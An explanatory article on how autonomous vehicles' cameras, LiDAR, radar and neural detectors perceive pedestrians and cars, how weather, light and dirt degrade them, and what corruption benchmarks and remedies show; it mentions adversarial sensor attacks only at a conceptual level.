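# Sensor Spoofing and Environmental Disturbance in the Neural Perception of Autonomous Vehicles

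## How an autonomous vehicle's sensors and neural networks detect objects

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or bus that can steer, accelerate and brake by itself, at least on some roads and in some weather. To do so safely, it must detect people and other vehicles, using cameras and, in many designs, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules, then turn the sensor data into a list of objects with positions, classes and speeds. Engineers call this stage perception.

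Perception can miss a real object or detect one that isn't there. Fog, darkness, low sun and dirt can cause both errors. An attacker can also cause them, for example by sticking a crafted pattern on a road sign or by sensor spoofing, which means sending a sensor a false physical signal so that it produces a false reading. Following one object through the system shows where these disturbances enter. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour.

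### What each sensor measures

Light from the sun, a street lamp or the car's headlights reflects off a pedestrian's coat into a camera, which records brightness and colour at each pixel. Cameras are best at capturing colour and fine texture. Waymo, the leading operator of driverless taxis in the United States, describes them in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) as the sensors that read street signs and the colours of traffic lights.

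A camera does not measure distance. A person 1.7 metres tall at 40 metres fills as many rows of pixels as a figure half that height at 20 metres. Networks can infer depth from cues such as where the person's feet meet the road, or from the difference between two cameras' views, but these estimates depend on the cues being present. Cameras also depend on the light in the scene, whereas LiDAR supplies its own (Waymo, 2026).

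The LiDAR sends out a short pulse of infrared laser light and times the echo. The range is R = c·Δt/2, where c is the speed of light and Δt is the time between pulse and echo, halved because the light travels out and back. An echo from the pedestrian returns after about 267 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured range by 15 centimetres. The scanning mechanism sets the horizontal and vertical angle of each beam. The range and two angles give one point in three dimensions, as described in *PRI-Net* (2026), a paper on locating drones. All the points of a scan form a point cloud.

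*Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025) reports that LiDAR has better ranging accuracy and resolution than cameras or radar. LiDAR's weakness is that its points are sparse. The beams spread out, so the density of points falls with the square of the range. A pedestrian who returns 200 points at 20 metres returns about 50 at 40 metres and 12 or 13 at 80. A pulse that never comes back adds no point, so it leaves the same gap whether the beam met open air or something absorbed the light.

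Automotive radar usually transmits a radio chirp, a tone whose frequency climbs steadily, and compares the echo with the tone it is transmitting when the echo returns. The echo has a lower frequency because it left earlier, and the difference grows with distance. *SpINRv2* (2025) gives the relation as f = S·2d/c, where f is the difference in frequency, S the rate at which the chirp climbs and d the distance. For a chirp that climbs 15 megahertz per microsecond, the pedestrian at 40 metres produces a difference of 4 megahertz. The smallest gap in depth that the radar can resolve between two objects is c/2B, where B is the bandwidth the chirp covers, or half a metre for a 300-megahertz sweep.

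Motion also shifts the frequency, through the Doppler effect. *DRO* (2025) writes the measured shift as the sum of a travel-time part and a Doppler part, so a single simple chirp cannot separate distance from speed. Car radars typically separate the two by comparing the echoes of many chirps sent in quick succession. This measures speed directly, whereas a camera or an ordinary pulsed LiDAR needs several readings to work it out.

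Radar measures only radial speed, which is movement towards or away from the sensor. A pedestrian who crosses at right angles to the beam has almost no radial speed, so once software subtracts the car's own motion, the echo resembles that of a stationary object such as a lamp post. Radar also measures angles coarsely. *On the Characterization and Limits of 4D Radar for Aided Inertial Navigation* (2026) explains that angular resolution depends on the spacing of the antennas and not on the chirp, so a wider frequency sweep does not improve it. At 40 metres, an error of two degrees shifts the pedestrian's measured position 1.4 metres to one side, which can place someone standing on the kerb in the lane. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies of attacks on perception, describe radar as robust in fog and rain but lower in resolution than cameras and LiDAR.

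Companies disagree about how many of these sensors a car needs. Waymo (2024) announced a vehicle with 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars, which together cover distances up to 500 metres. Tesla's driver-assistance system builds its model of the surroundings from cameras. A car with several types of sensor combines their data into one estimate, a step called sensor fusion.

### From sensor data to a scored box

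A detector is a neural network that outputs boxes around objects, each with a class (the kind of object) and a confidence score. For a pedestrian, a camera detector might output a box 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, the class "pedestrian" and the score 0.83. A LiDAR detector outputs three-dimensional boxes. The score usually runs from 0 to 1, but it is a probability only if engineers have calibrated it against real outcomes, and a network can give a wrong detection a score of 0.99. Since detectors produce many low-scoring boxes, engineers set a confidence threshold and discard the boxes below it.

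Researchers grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. They usually measure the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose both boxes are 50 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall. If the detector's box sits 10 pixels to the right of the hand-drawn one, the two share 4,000 pixels out of 6,000, an IoU of 0.67. At 20 pixels, they share 3,000 out of 7,000, an IoU of 0.43. A pedestrian detection commonly needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct, so the 10-pixel error passes and the 20-pixel error counts as both a miss and a false alarm, although the car might well have braked in either case.

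Suppose a detector outputs eight boxes for a set of images containing five pedestrians. The boxes with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 each contain a pedestrian. The box at 0.60 contains a postbox, the one at 0.45 a fourth pedestrian, those at 0.30 and 0.20 shadows, and the one at 0.15 the fifth pedestrian, half hidden behind a van. The score threshold determines which boxes reach the rest of the system.

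| Confidence threshold | Pedestrians found | Pedestrians missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.40 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 62.5% | 100% |

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds. A lower threshold lets the detector find the person behind the van, but it also makes the car brake for shadows. No threshold in the table avoids both errors, and doing so would require a better detector or better data.

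Average precision (AP) summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall in one score from 0 to 100. Researchers lower the threshold step by step, record the precision each time the detector finds another real pedestrian, and average those values. Here they are 100, 100, 100, 80 and 62.5, so the AP is 88.5. A pedestrian the detector misses at every threshold counts as zero. Formally, AP is the area under the precision-recall curve. Benchmarks differ somewhat in how they compute it and how they match predicted boxes to real objects, so AP figures from two datasets are rarely comparable.

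Average precision (AP) is useful for comparing detectors on the same data, but it is a poor measure of safety. It averages performance over all confidence thresholds, although a car runs at only one. It often gives a pedestrian 10 metres away no more weight than one 60 metres away. It also treats each image separately, although a moving car collects ten or more frames every second.

### From the box to the brakes

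A tracker links an object's boxes from successive frames into a track and uses it to estimate the object's speed and heading. The planner predicts where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds and computes a path and speed for the car. The controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Khan and colleagues stress that every module relies on the output of the one before it. If the pedestrian is missing from the list of objects, the planner has no basis for slowing the car.

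The danger of failing to detect a pedestrian depends on how long the failure lasts. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car braking firmly on a dry road stops in about 14 metres, and a half-second delay in computing and brakes adds 7. The car therefore has to start reacting by the time the pedestrian is 21 metres away. If the pedestrian is 40 metres away at first, the car reaches that point in 1.4 seconds. At ten scans a second, perception could miss the pedestrian 14 times in a row and the car would still stop in time. At 80 kilometres per hour, the stopping distance on the same assumptions is 46 metres, so the car would hit the pedestrian even if it detected them immediately.

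The car processes a false object the same way as a real one. If a phantom pedestrian lasts long enough, the tracker assigns it a track, the planner computes a stop, and the car brakes, which can cause a rear-end collision. Trackers filter out brief phantoms by requiring several detections before they confirm an object. This also delays the response to real pedestrians, a trade-off similar to the one between misses and false alarms.

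Commercial systems don't fully separate these stages. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data into objects and "embeddings", lists of numbers that carry more detail than a box does. A second network uses both to predict other road users' movements and generate a path for the car, and a separate validation layer checks that path before the car follows it. This check can stop an unsafe path near a pedestrian the system has detected, but it might not stop a path through one it has missed, because in Waymo's account the same model supplies the objects and signals that support the validation.

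Tesla, Wayve and Waabi use "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo told Axios that pure versions of this design did not meet its safety bar. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that the contrast between the two companies is exaggerated. It cites EMMA, a Waymo research model that maps camera data straight to planned paths but also outputs the objects it has detected. An end-to-end network must still encode a pedestrian in its internal values to react to one, but if it doesn't output a list of objects, engineers have a harder time finding where that information was lost.

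### Who takes over when perception fails

The consequences also depend on whether a person is supervising. The engineering association SAE International defines six levels of driving automation. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, distinguishes them by who drives and who monitors the road. Up to Level 2, the human is the driver and monitors the road, even while the system steers and brakes. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4, the system needs no human driver within a limited service area. Level 5 would remove that limit, but no such vehicle exists.

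Driver assistance means Level 2 or below, and NHTSA states that every vehicle on sale in the United States requires the driver's full attention. That includes cars with Tesla's most advanced feature. Tesla's manual chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* tells drivers to be ready to take over at all times. If something blocks a camera, the feature may switch off with a chime and an alert, and the driver must take the wheel immediately.

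A driverless taxi has no driver to alert, so it must recognise when it can no longer perceive the road well enough and then bring itself to a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot drive safely. Its operator also restricts it to an operational design domain, the roads, weather and speeds for which the system was built. Tesla now has both driver-assistance systems and driverless taxis. In December 2026, Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company's Cybercab, which has no pedals or steering wheel, was carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas. Kothari could not establish how many of the 10 million miles were driven with a supervisor on board.

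The distinction affects what a safety record can prove. A crash in a supervised car involves a failure by the human supervisor as well as a possible failure of perception, and a record without crashes may include perception errors that the human corrected without anyone noticing. Waymo similarly argues, in its own favour, that supervised driving can hide situations that people "unconsciously smooth over".

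### Four sources of error

If the car in the example never brakes, a sensor may be faulty. A camera may have stopped sending frames, or a knock may have turned a LiDAR by one degree, which shifts the pedestrian's measured position 70 centimetres sideways at 40 metres. A self-test easily detects the failed camera, but the misaligned LiDAR is harder to detect because its data still look normal.

A sensor that works as designed can still collect little useful data in some conditions. Low sun can saturate a camera's pixels, and fog can scatter a laser pulse before it reaches a pedestrian. Repairing the sensor does not help in these cases, but cleaning the lens, using another type of sensor or driving more slowly may. Researchers call a natural disturbance of sensor data a corruption, and they often simulate corruptions to test detectors.

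In other cases the data are good but the network interprets them incorrectly. For example, it may not recognize a pedestrian carrying a sheet of plywood, even though anyone looking at the image would see her, because few people in the training images were carrying plywood. A difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it processes in use is called a distribution shift. More varied training data can reduce this difference.

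Finally, someone may have caused the error deliberately by interfering with the sensor or altering the scene. Remedies then have to account for an attacker who can adapt to them.

These categories overlap somewhat. Fog removes information from an image and also makes it unlike the sunny images the network trained on. Retraining on foggy images can help the network handle their unfamiliar appearance, but it cannot restore the missing information. A crafted sticker, by contrast, exploits the network's tendency to misread good data, while the camera works normally. If a vehicle hits a pedestrian it failed to detect, investigators may need the raw sensor recordings to determine the cause, because the list of detected objects omits the pedestrian in every case.

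*Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) was an early survey to consider natural and deliberate disturbances together. It defines robustness as the ability to make the correct decision even when conditions are degraded, whether by ordinary "nuisances and data transformations" or by adversarial perturbations, which are changes crafted to make a system err. After the opening, the survey deals with attacks and defences against them.

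Their formal definition is still useful. Let f be the detector, x the original signal and g(x) the altered one. The alteration is adversarial if f(g(x)) ≠ f(x) while the distortion between g(x) and x stays below a limit ε. This means the detector's output changes although the information in the signal barely does. Dense fog would not meet this definition, because it destroys information.

Attacks also differ from weather in that they are chosen to exploit the network, so good results in bad weather do not carry over to them. Weather does not depend on the network, which makes an average error rate over many foggy scenes informative. An attacker, however, searches the permitted changes for the most damaging one, and a network with a low average loss can still have a very high maximum loss. Adversarial training, a defence in which engineers train the network on attacked examples, therefore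 targets the maximum. In the formula given by Modas and colleagues, training minimises the average, over all scenes, of the maximum loss that any permitted change can produce. Resistance to small crafted changes is, in turn, weak evidence of resistance to fog.

### What attackers know and what success means

A removal attack makes perception miss a real object, and a creation attack makes it report an object that does not exist. Modas and colleagues add attacks that change an object's perceived class, such as from a stop sign to a speed limit sign, and attacks that counterfeit a signal such as GPS. The attacker may aim a device at the sensor, place a specially shaped object on the road, or attach a printed patch to something already there.

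Attackers also differ in how much they know about the target network. In a white-box attack, they have complete knowledge of it, including its architecture, parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, they know none of its internals and can only observe its output. Grey-box attacks fall in between. A pattern computed on a known network sometimes also fools an unknown one, which researchers call transferability. In the 2020 survey, though, attacks with objects and patches mostly relied on white-box access and generally transferred poorly. The survey calls white- and grey-box settings unrealistic because a real attacker might not know the system that well.

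Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the intended error, so its meaning depends on what counts as an attempt. A removal attack might succeed on 80% of individual frames. The car in the example could tolerate 14 missed scans, and if each scan were an independent trial, the chance of missing all 14 would be 0.8 to the power of 14, or about 4%. In practice, scans are not independent, because the same patch at nearly the same angle tends to work, or fail, many times in a row. The true chance could therefore be far higher, and it cannot be calculated from the per-frame rate alone. A success rate that counts each whole approach to the object as one attempt is closer to what matters on the road.

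Researchers can study perception by altering recorded images or point clouds, running a simulated car, testing real sensors on a closed track, or observing vehicles in traffic. Digital edits are inexpensive and exact, but they don't show whether a printed patch would still work as distance, angle and light change. Modas and colleagues distinguished edits to the signal inside the vehicle from physical attacks because anyone able to make such edits already has complete access to the system. They also warned that many experiments used only a few similar networks and datasets. Six years later, Khan and colleagues still listed limited real-world testing and a bias towards short evaluations among the main gaps in the 48 studies they reviewed.

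## How weather, light and dirt degrade sensors and detectors

Bad weather weakens some sensors' signals more than others', because visible light, laser pulses and radio waves interact differently with water, dust and mud.

### Fog

Fog droplets scatter away some of the light travelling from a pedestrian to the camera. They also scatter daylight into the camera, which adds a pale haze to the image. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, model the brightness of a pixel in fog as I = J·t + A(1 − t), where J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and t is the share of the light that gets through. That share falls exponentially with distance d, as t = exp(−βd), and β is larger in denser fog.

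If the pedestrian stands against a background of plain fog, their contrast is (I − A)/A, and the formula reduces to C = C₀·exp(−βd), where C₀ is the contrast in clear air. Visibility V is the distance at which contrast falls to the lowest level a person can see. V is about 3.9/β if that threshold is 2%, and 3/β if it is 5%, the value Mohamed and Huang use.

A LiDAR pulse crosses the fog twice, out and back. In *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021), Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues use a model of the sensor's optics to derive that an echo from range R keeps exp(−2βR) of its clear-air strength, where β is the fog's attenuation coefficient.

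If visibility is 50 metres, β is 0.078 per metre. A pedestrian 40 metres ahead then keeps about 4% of their contrast and returns about 0.2% of the laser energy they would in clear air. Because echoes also weaken with the square of the distance, this echo is roughly as strong as one from the same pedestrian 900 metres away on a clear day.

A car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour covers 8 metres during a half-second reaction and 20 more while braking at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs about 28 metres to stop. The perception system therefore has 12 metres, or 0.7 seconds, to detect the pedestrian after the 40-metre mark. At 28 metres, the last point to brake and avoid a collision, the contrast has risen to about 11% and the laser echo to just over 1%.

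The example assumes uniform fog and the same β for visible and infrared light, and it ignores light that droplets scatter more than once. It also assumes a dry road. If the car could brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it would need 43 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian even after detecting them at 40. If visibility is defined by the 5% threshold, 9% of the pedestrian's contrast and 0.8% of the laser energy remain. Even a correct visibility figure doesn't specify droplet size. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) simulated LiDAR scans from droplet sizes and reports that accuracy on cars fell by about 10% in dense fog, where a simulation based on visibility alone was too optimistic.

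Fog also creates false points. Many LiDARs report only the strongest peak in each returning signal. If nearby droplets return a stronger echo than a pedestrian does, the sensor reports a point in mid-air and the pedestrian disappears from the scan. Hahner and colleagues show a real recording in which false points filled the open space on one side of the road, where no solid object returned a stronger echo. Almost none appeared on the other side, where there was a hill. Their LiDAR could also report the last echo of each pulse, which reduced the false points but left a significant number.

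*Fog-FWL* (2026) finds that this kind of peak detection discards most of the echoes from objects in dense fog. Some of the loss therefore happens inside the sensor, and a LiDAR that recorded the whole returning waveform might recover it. However, the dataset's real recordings were made in artificial fog, and detection results are not yet available.

Radar works almost normally in fog. Car radars use wavelengths of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so the waves pass with little scattering.

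### Rain and snow

Raindrops are much larger than fog droplets and far fewer, so they scatter less light for the same amount of water. Much of the harm comes from wet surfaces. A drop on a camera's cover acts as a small lens and distorts part of the image. A wet road reflects laser pulses forward, away from the car, and leaves holes in the point cloud where the road should be. Spray behind a lorry is as opaque as fog for a few seconds. Heavy rain weakens car radar by about 10 decibels per kilometre, so an echo from 40 metres loses only about a sixth of its power.

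Falling snowflakes can return their own echoes. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) counted these echoes in WADS-3D, a dataset from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, and found that they made up 9% of the points in an average scan and 28% in the worst one. Snow also changes the scene when it builds up on the ground and on the sensors themselves, as it does in some drives in the *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (CADC, 2020), recorded around Waterloo, Ontario.

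### Low sun, darkness, dust and dirt

Light from a low sun scatters inside the lens and off dirt on the cover, spreading a veil of glare over part of the image. If this veil is nine times as bright as the background behind a pedestrian, the pedestrian's contrast falls to a tenth. The veil does not thin as the car approaches the pedestrian, as fog does, but stays until the car turns or something blocks the sun. Software can subtract an even veil as long as the pixels have not saturated, or reached their maximum value. In saturated pixels, pedestrian and background look identical and no processing can separate them. A shorter exposure prevents saturation, but it can leave a person in the shade almost black.

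Sunlight also contains infrared light at the wavelengths LiDAR uses. This light raises the background level in the LiDAR receiver and hides weak echoes, but it does not affect radar.

In darkness a camera collects too few photons. The random variation in the photon count is proportional to the square root of the count, so with a hundredth of the light, noise is ten times as large relative to the signal. A longer exposure gathers more light but blurs anything that moves. Darkness does not weaken LiDAR or radar.

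Airborne dust scatters light much as fog does, but often forms dense clouds with sharp edges. LiDAR may register the near side of a cloud as a surface, as it does with exhaust smoke. Dust and glare are also central to the US regulator's investigation of crashes involving Tesla's camera-only system.

Unlike bad weather or poor light, dirt on a sensor moves with the car. A splash of mud on a camera's cover hides the same pixels in every frame, so collecting more frames does not help. Mud on a LiDAR window blocks the same beams in every scan and leaves a gap that looks like open road. Wet snow or ice on a radar's cover can absorb much of its signal, even though falling snow barely affects it.

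A weather label is a poor guide to how well a camera can see. *RAF* (2026), a study of sensor fusion, sorted the 58 recordings in the bad-weather dataset K-Radar by what the camera could still see. The camera had a clear view in 21 and a partly blocked one in 28. In the other 9, snow, rain or fog covered the whole image and no object was visible.

### Why networks fail while objects are still visible

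A detector may miss a pedestrian at 11% of normal contrast, even though a person can usually still see one. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang et al., 2023) tested detectors in simulated snow that was light enough for people to detect the objects. The camera-only detector BEVFormer scored 41.7 on clean images and 5.7 in the snow.

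Distribution shift partly explains why fog degrades camera-based detectors. A network's filters are tuned to the edge strengths common in its training images, and many networks also store the mean and variance of their activations from training. Fog compresses pixel values into a narrow range, so edges become too faint for the filters and the stored statistics no longer match the activations.

Image networks also rely heavily on fine texture, which disappears first as contrast falls. Suppose a pedestrian's outline differs from the wall behind by 100 brightness levels out of 255, and the weave of their coat varies by 5. If contrast drops to 4% of its original value, the outline still differs by 4 levels, but the weave varies by only 0.2, which is too little for an ordinary 8-bit image to record.

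Weather can also look like an object to a LiDAR network. A pedestrian at 80 metres may return only a dozen points, and a clump of snowflakes or a patch of spray can easily return as many. When Yang and Bos examined false detections in heavy snow, most were boxes around background containing no car, and few were misplaced boxes around real cars.

### Benchmarks with simulated corruptions

Researchers can't control when fog occurs, so they usually add it to clear recordings. *DeepTest* (2018) applied fog, rain and blur to road images and checked whether the networks' steering angles changed. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned such edits into a standard test for image classifiers, ImageNet-C, which has 15 types of corruption.

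Dong and colleagues extended the approach to 3D detection with 27 corruptions at five severities each. Four imitate weather, and the rest imitate sensor noise, motion, unusual or deformed objects, and misalignment between sensors. The team applied them to the public driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. Every detector had been trained on the uncorrupted data.

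The KITTI-C scores below are AP for cars at moderate difficulty, averaged over the five severities. The last column averages all the corruptions that apply to each detector, so it is not comparable between sensor types.

| KITTI-C detector | Sensors | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog | Sunlight | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | LiDAR | 81.6 | 52.3 | 52.6 | 74.1 | 78.3 | 70.5 |
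| PointPillars | LiDAR | 78.4 | 36.5 | 36.2 | 64.3 | 62.3 | 65.5 |
| PointRCNN | LiDAR | 80.6 | 50.4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 62.8 | 67.7 |
| Part-A² | LiDAR | 82.5 | 42.7 | 41.6 | 71.6 | 76.5 | 69.9 |
| PV-RCNN | LiDAR | 84.4 | 52.4 | 51.6 | 79.5 | 79.9 | 72.6 |
| 3DSSD | LiDAR | 80.0 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 45.9 | 26.1 | 60.6 |
| SMOKE | Camera | 7.1 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| PGD | Camera | 8.1 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
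| ImVoxelNet | Camera | 11.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 10.1 | 3.1 |
| EPNet | Both | 82.7 | 34.6 | 36.3 | 44.4 | 69.7 | 67.8 |
| Focals Conv | Both | 85.9 | 34.8 | 41.3 | 44.6 | 81.0 | 71.9 |

The nuScenes-C scores are mean average precision (mAP), the average of AP over ten classes of object.

| nuScenes-C detector | Sensors | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog | Sunlight | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
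| PointPillars | LiDAR | 27.7 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 24.5 | 23.7 | 23.4 |
| SSN | LiDAR | 46.7 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 41.6 | 40.3 | 40.4 |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 54.2 | 49.8 |
| FCOS3D | Camera | 23.9 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 17.2 | 10.3 |
| PGD | Camera | 23.2 | 2.3 | 13.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 10.7 |
| DETR3D | Camera | 34.7 | 5.1 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 34.7 | 18.6 |
| BEVFormer | Camera | 41.7 | 5.7 | 25.0 | 32.8 | 41.7 | 22.8 |
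| FUTR3D | Both | 64.2 | 52.7 | 58.4 | 53.2 | 57.7 | 57.0 |
| TransFusion | Both | 66.4 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 58.7 |
| BEVFusion | Both | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 61.0 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that detectors which fuse LiDAR and camera data are more robust. That holds on nuScenes-C and when only one sensor's data are corrupted, but the KITTI-C weather results contradict it. Focals Conv, a fusion detector, had the best score on clean data, yet in fog it scored 44.6, while PV-RCNN, which uses only LiDAR, scored 79.5. Simulated fog corrupts both the LiDAR and camera data, and the bad camera data made Focals Conv less accurate than it could have been with LiDAR alone. Fusion networks built specifically for fog try to avoid this problem.

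The effect of weather also differs between the two benchmarks. Snow and rain lowered every detector's score on KITTI-C by more than 35%, but most LiDAR and fusion detectors on nuScenes-C lost little. Dong and colleagues think this is because nuScenes includes rainy drives, so its detectors had already been trained on rain. *Improving Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model against Weather Corruption* (2024) uses KITTI partly to avoid this overlap. The scoring rules also differ. KITTI requires a car's box to overlap the true one with an IoU of at least 0.7, while nuScenes only measures the distance between their centres, so a slightly misshapen box lowers the score less on nuScenes.

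On nuScenes-C, errors added to the software that corrects LiDAR scans for the car's own motion lowered detection scores more than weather did. BEVFusion's score fell to 27.6 and TransFusion's to 9.0.

Newer fusion detectors have improved modestly on these tests. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports that its lighter version averages 63.1 on nuScenes-C, 2 points above BEVFusion, and loses less than 3 points to weather. However, averages can hide a sudden failure. *MSC-Bench* (2025) tested six fusion detectors and found that their performance in fog was stable at the two lower severities but dropped sharply at the third. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) found that corrupted LiDAR data hurt every fusion detector it tested more than corrupted images did.

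### Whether simulated weather predicts real performance

Hahner and colleagues tested five of the LiDAR detectors from KITTI-C on real fog. They used Seeing Through Fog, a European dataset with separate test sets for clear weather (1,847 scenes), light fog (946) and dense fog (786). The table gives AP for cars of moderate difficulty at a looser IoU threshold of 0.5. The last column gives each detector's AP after training that included simulated fog.

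| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Dense fog, after fog training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 77.1 | 70.2 | 46.0 | 47.4 |
| PointRCNN | 76.5 | 71.5 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| SECOND | 75.2 | 70.1 | 43.0 | 44.0 |
| Part-A² | 73.8 | 65.9 | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| PointPillars | 74.6 | 68.5 | 35.2 | 39.1 |

KITTI-C, which uses this team's fog simulation, predicts the order of the detectors well. PV-RCNN comes first in both the simulated fog and real dense fog, Part-A² fourth and PointPillars last, while SECOND and PointRCNN swap places. KITTI-C predicts how many objects a detector will miss much less well. PV-RCNN lost 6% of its car score in simulated fog of mixed density and 40% in real dense fog.

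For pedestrians, the simulation instead overstates the effect of fog. PV-RCNN's pedestrian score on KITTI-C falls from 54.5 to 0.7 in fog. That 0.7 is an average over five severities, so the score must have been below 4 even in the lightest fog. Visibility in that fog is about 600 metres, and a pedestrian 40 metres away still returns two-thirds as much laser energy as in clear air. In real dense fog, PV-RCNN scored 41.9 on pedestrians. The real test accepted much looser boxes, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The near-zero score probably reflects the networks' sensitivity to a quirk of the simulated data.

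Simulated rain can overstate how much real rain degrades camera-based detectors. It cut the score of one such detector, BEVFormer, on nuScenes from 41.7 to 25.0. In the dataset's real rainy scenes, BEVFormer scored 44.0, slightly more than its 41.0 in sunny ones. LiDAR and fusion detectors scored about the same in real and simulated rain.

Real recordings made in bad weather or at night are hard to interpret because their scenes also differ from other scenes in other ways. CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR and needs no daylight, scored 56.7 in the daytime scenes of nuScenes and 31.0 in the night scenes. Darkness cannot explain this 45% drop, so the night scenes must be harder for other reasons. The camera detector BEVFormer fell only slightly more, by 49% (from 41.9 to 21.2), so its drop is weak evidence of how darkness affects camera detectors.

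Yang and Bos tested five LiDAR detectors on WADS-3D and CADC, sorted the scans by the amount of falling snow, and found that AP for cars rose as the snow became heavier. Cars in heavier snow returned more points, and the number of points on a car was the main predictor of whether a detector found it. The amount of falling snow had almost no predictive value of its own. Their explanation is that snow on a parked or moving car makes it bulkier, and that the snow's rough white surface scatters laser light back to the sensor, whereas glossy paint reflects it away at steep angles. Every scan contained snow, so the result does not show that detectors work better in snow than in clear weather. It also covers only cars, and snow may not make pedestrians easier to detect.

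A fairer comparison needs the same road with and without snow. In *How Hard is Snow?*, Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025) paired each of CADC's 74 labelled snowy sequences with a clear drive from the same period, usually on the same road, although 21 had no close match. Their preliminary results suggest that snow acts partly as random noise, which more training cannot remove, and partly as unfamiliar data, which a network can learn. They also note that existing snow simulations omit the snow that settles on roads and cars, the effect that Yang and Bos found to matter most.

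Training a detector on more realistic-looking simulated fog does not necessarily make it work better in real fog. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of simulated foggy images, and the participants preferred the new simulation to an older one in 93% of comparisons. But detectors trained on the two kinds of fog performed about equally well on real fog.

### Training, denoising and adaptation

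The most common remedy is to train on simulated weather. Hahner and colleagues improved car detection in real dense fog by 1.0 to 4.6 points this way, with little change in clear weather. Those gains recover at most about 13% of the gap between clear weather and dense fog. Either the simulation is missing something important or most of the information is lost before the network can use it. The second explanation is more likely at longer ranges, given the 0.2% echo. For pedestrians, PointRCNN gained 5 points and PV-RCNN lost 1. The group's later paper, *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022), reports consistent gains on real snow from a simulation that also includes wet ground.

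The evidence is weaker for cameras. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on 270,000 images with simulated fog and tested them on 1,140 real foggy images. The detectors scored 5.9 and 6.3, slightly below the 6.5 of a detector trained only on clear weather. A detector trained on about 800 of the real foggy images scored 25.5 on the ones held back for testing. Some of that advantage comes from training on images from the same camera and roads as the test images, but the result still suggests that a few hundred relevant real images can help more than hundreds of thousands of simulated ones.

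Simulated fog was more useful as preparation for training on real fog. With standard settings, training on simulated images before real ones lowered the score to between 23.6 and 24.9. When the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold, so that the network changed more with each batch of real images, scores rose to between 25.7 and 26.7. The best score came from the older simulation, which people had found less realistic. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) similarly treats generated snow as a supplement to real snow scans and finds the real scans more valuable.

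Dong and colleagues found that several standard, general-purpose ways of varying the training data, such as deleting points or mixing parts of different scans, hardly improved robustness.

Denoising removes weather points before the detector processes the scan. Yang and Bos raised AP by an average of 6.72% on WADS-3D by filtering out snow, but gained almost nothing on CADC. The CADC scans came from a less detailed LiDAR that recorded fewer snow points, and the detectors had trained on other CADC scans. To remove fog, Hahner and colleagues kept only the points that appeared in both the strongest and the last echo, since the others could not belong to a solid object. This raised AP for cars in dense fog by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

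Filters that remove snow from LiDAR data can also delete real objects. Tang and colleagues note that these filters remove some genuine points, miss some snow, and cannot restore what the snow was hiding. *LIORNet* (2026) is designed to delete fewer genuine points by using a rule based on a point's height and the distance at which a LiDAR can theoretically detect snow. A distant pedestrian may appear as only a dozen points, so deleting even a few could make the pedestrian harder to detect.

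Adaptation adjusts a trained network to new conditions without people having to label new data. *ICM* (2026) combines 2,975 labelled images from clear weather with 1,600 unlabelled images from night, fog, rain and snow. *Improving Batch Normalization with TTA for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving* (2024) adapts the network while it is in use, by updating stored statistics that fog makes inaccurate. Its tests use KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, so they have the weaknesses of simulated weather.

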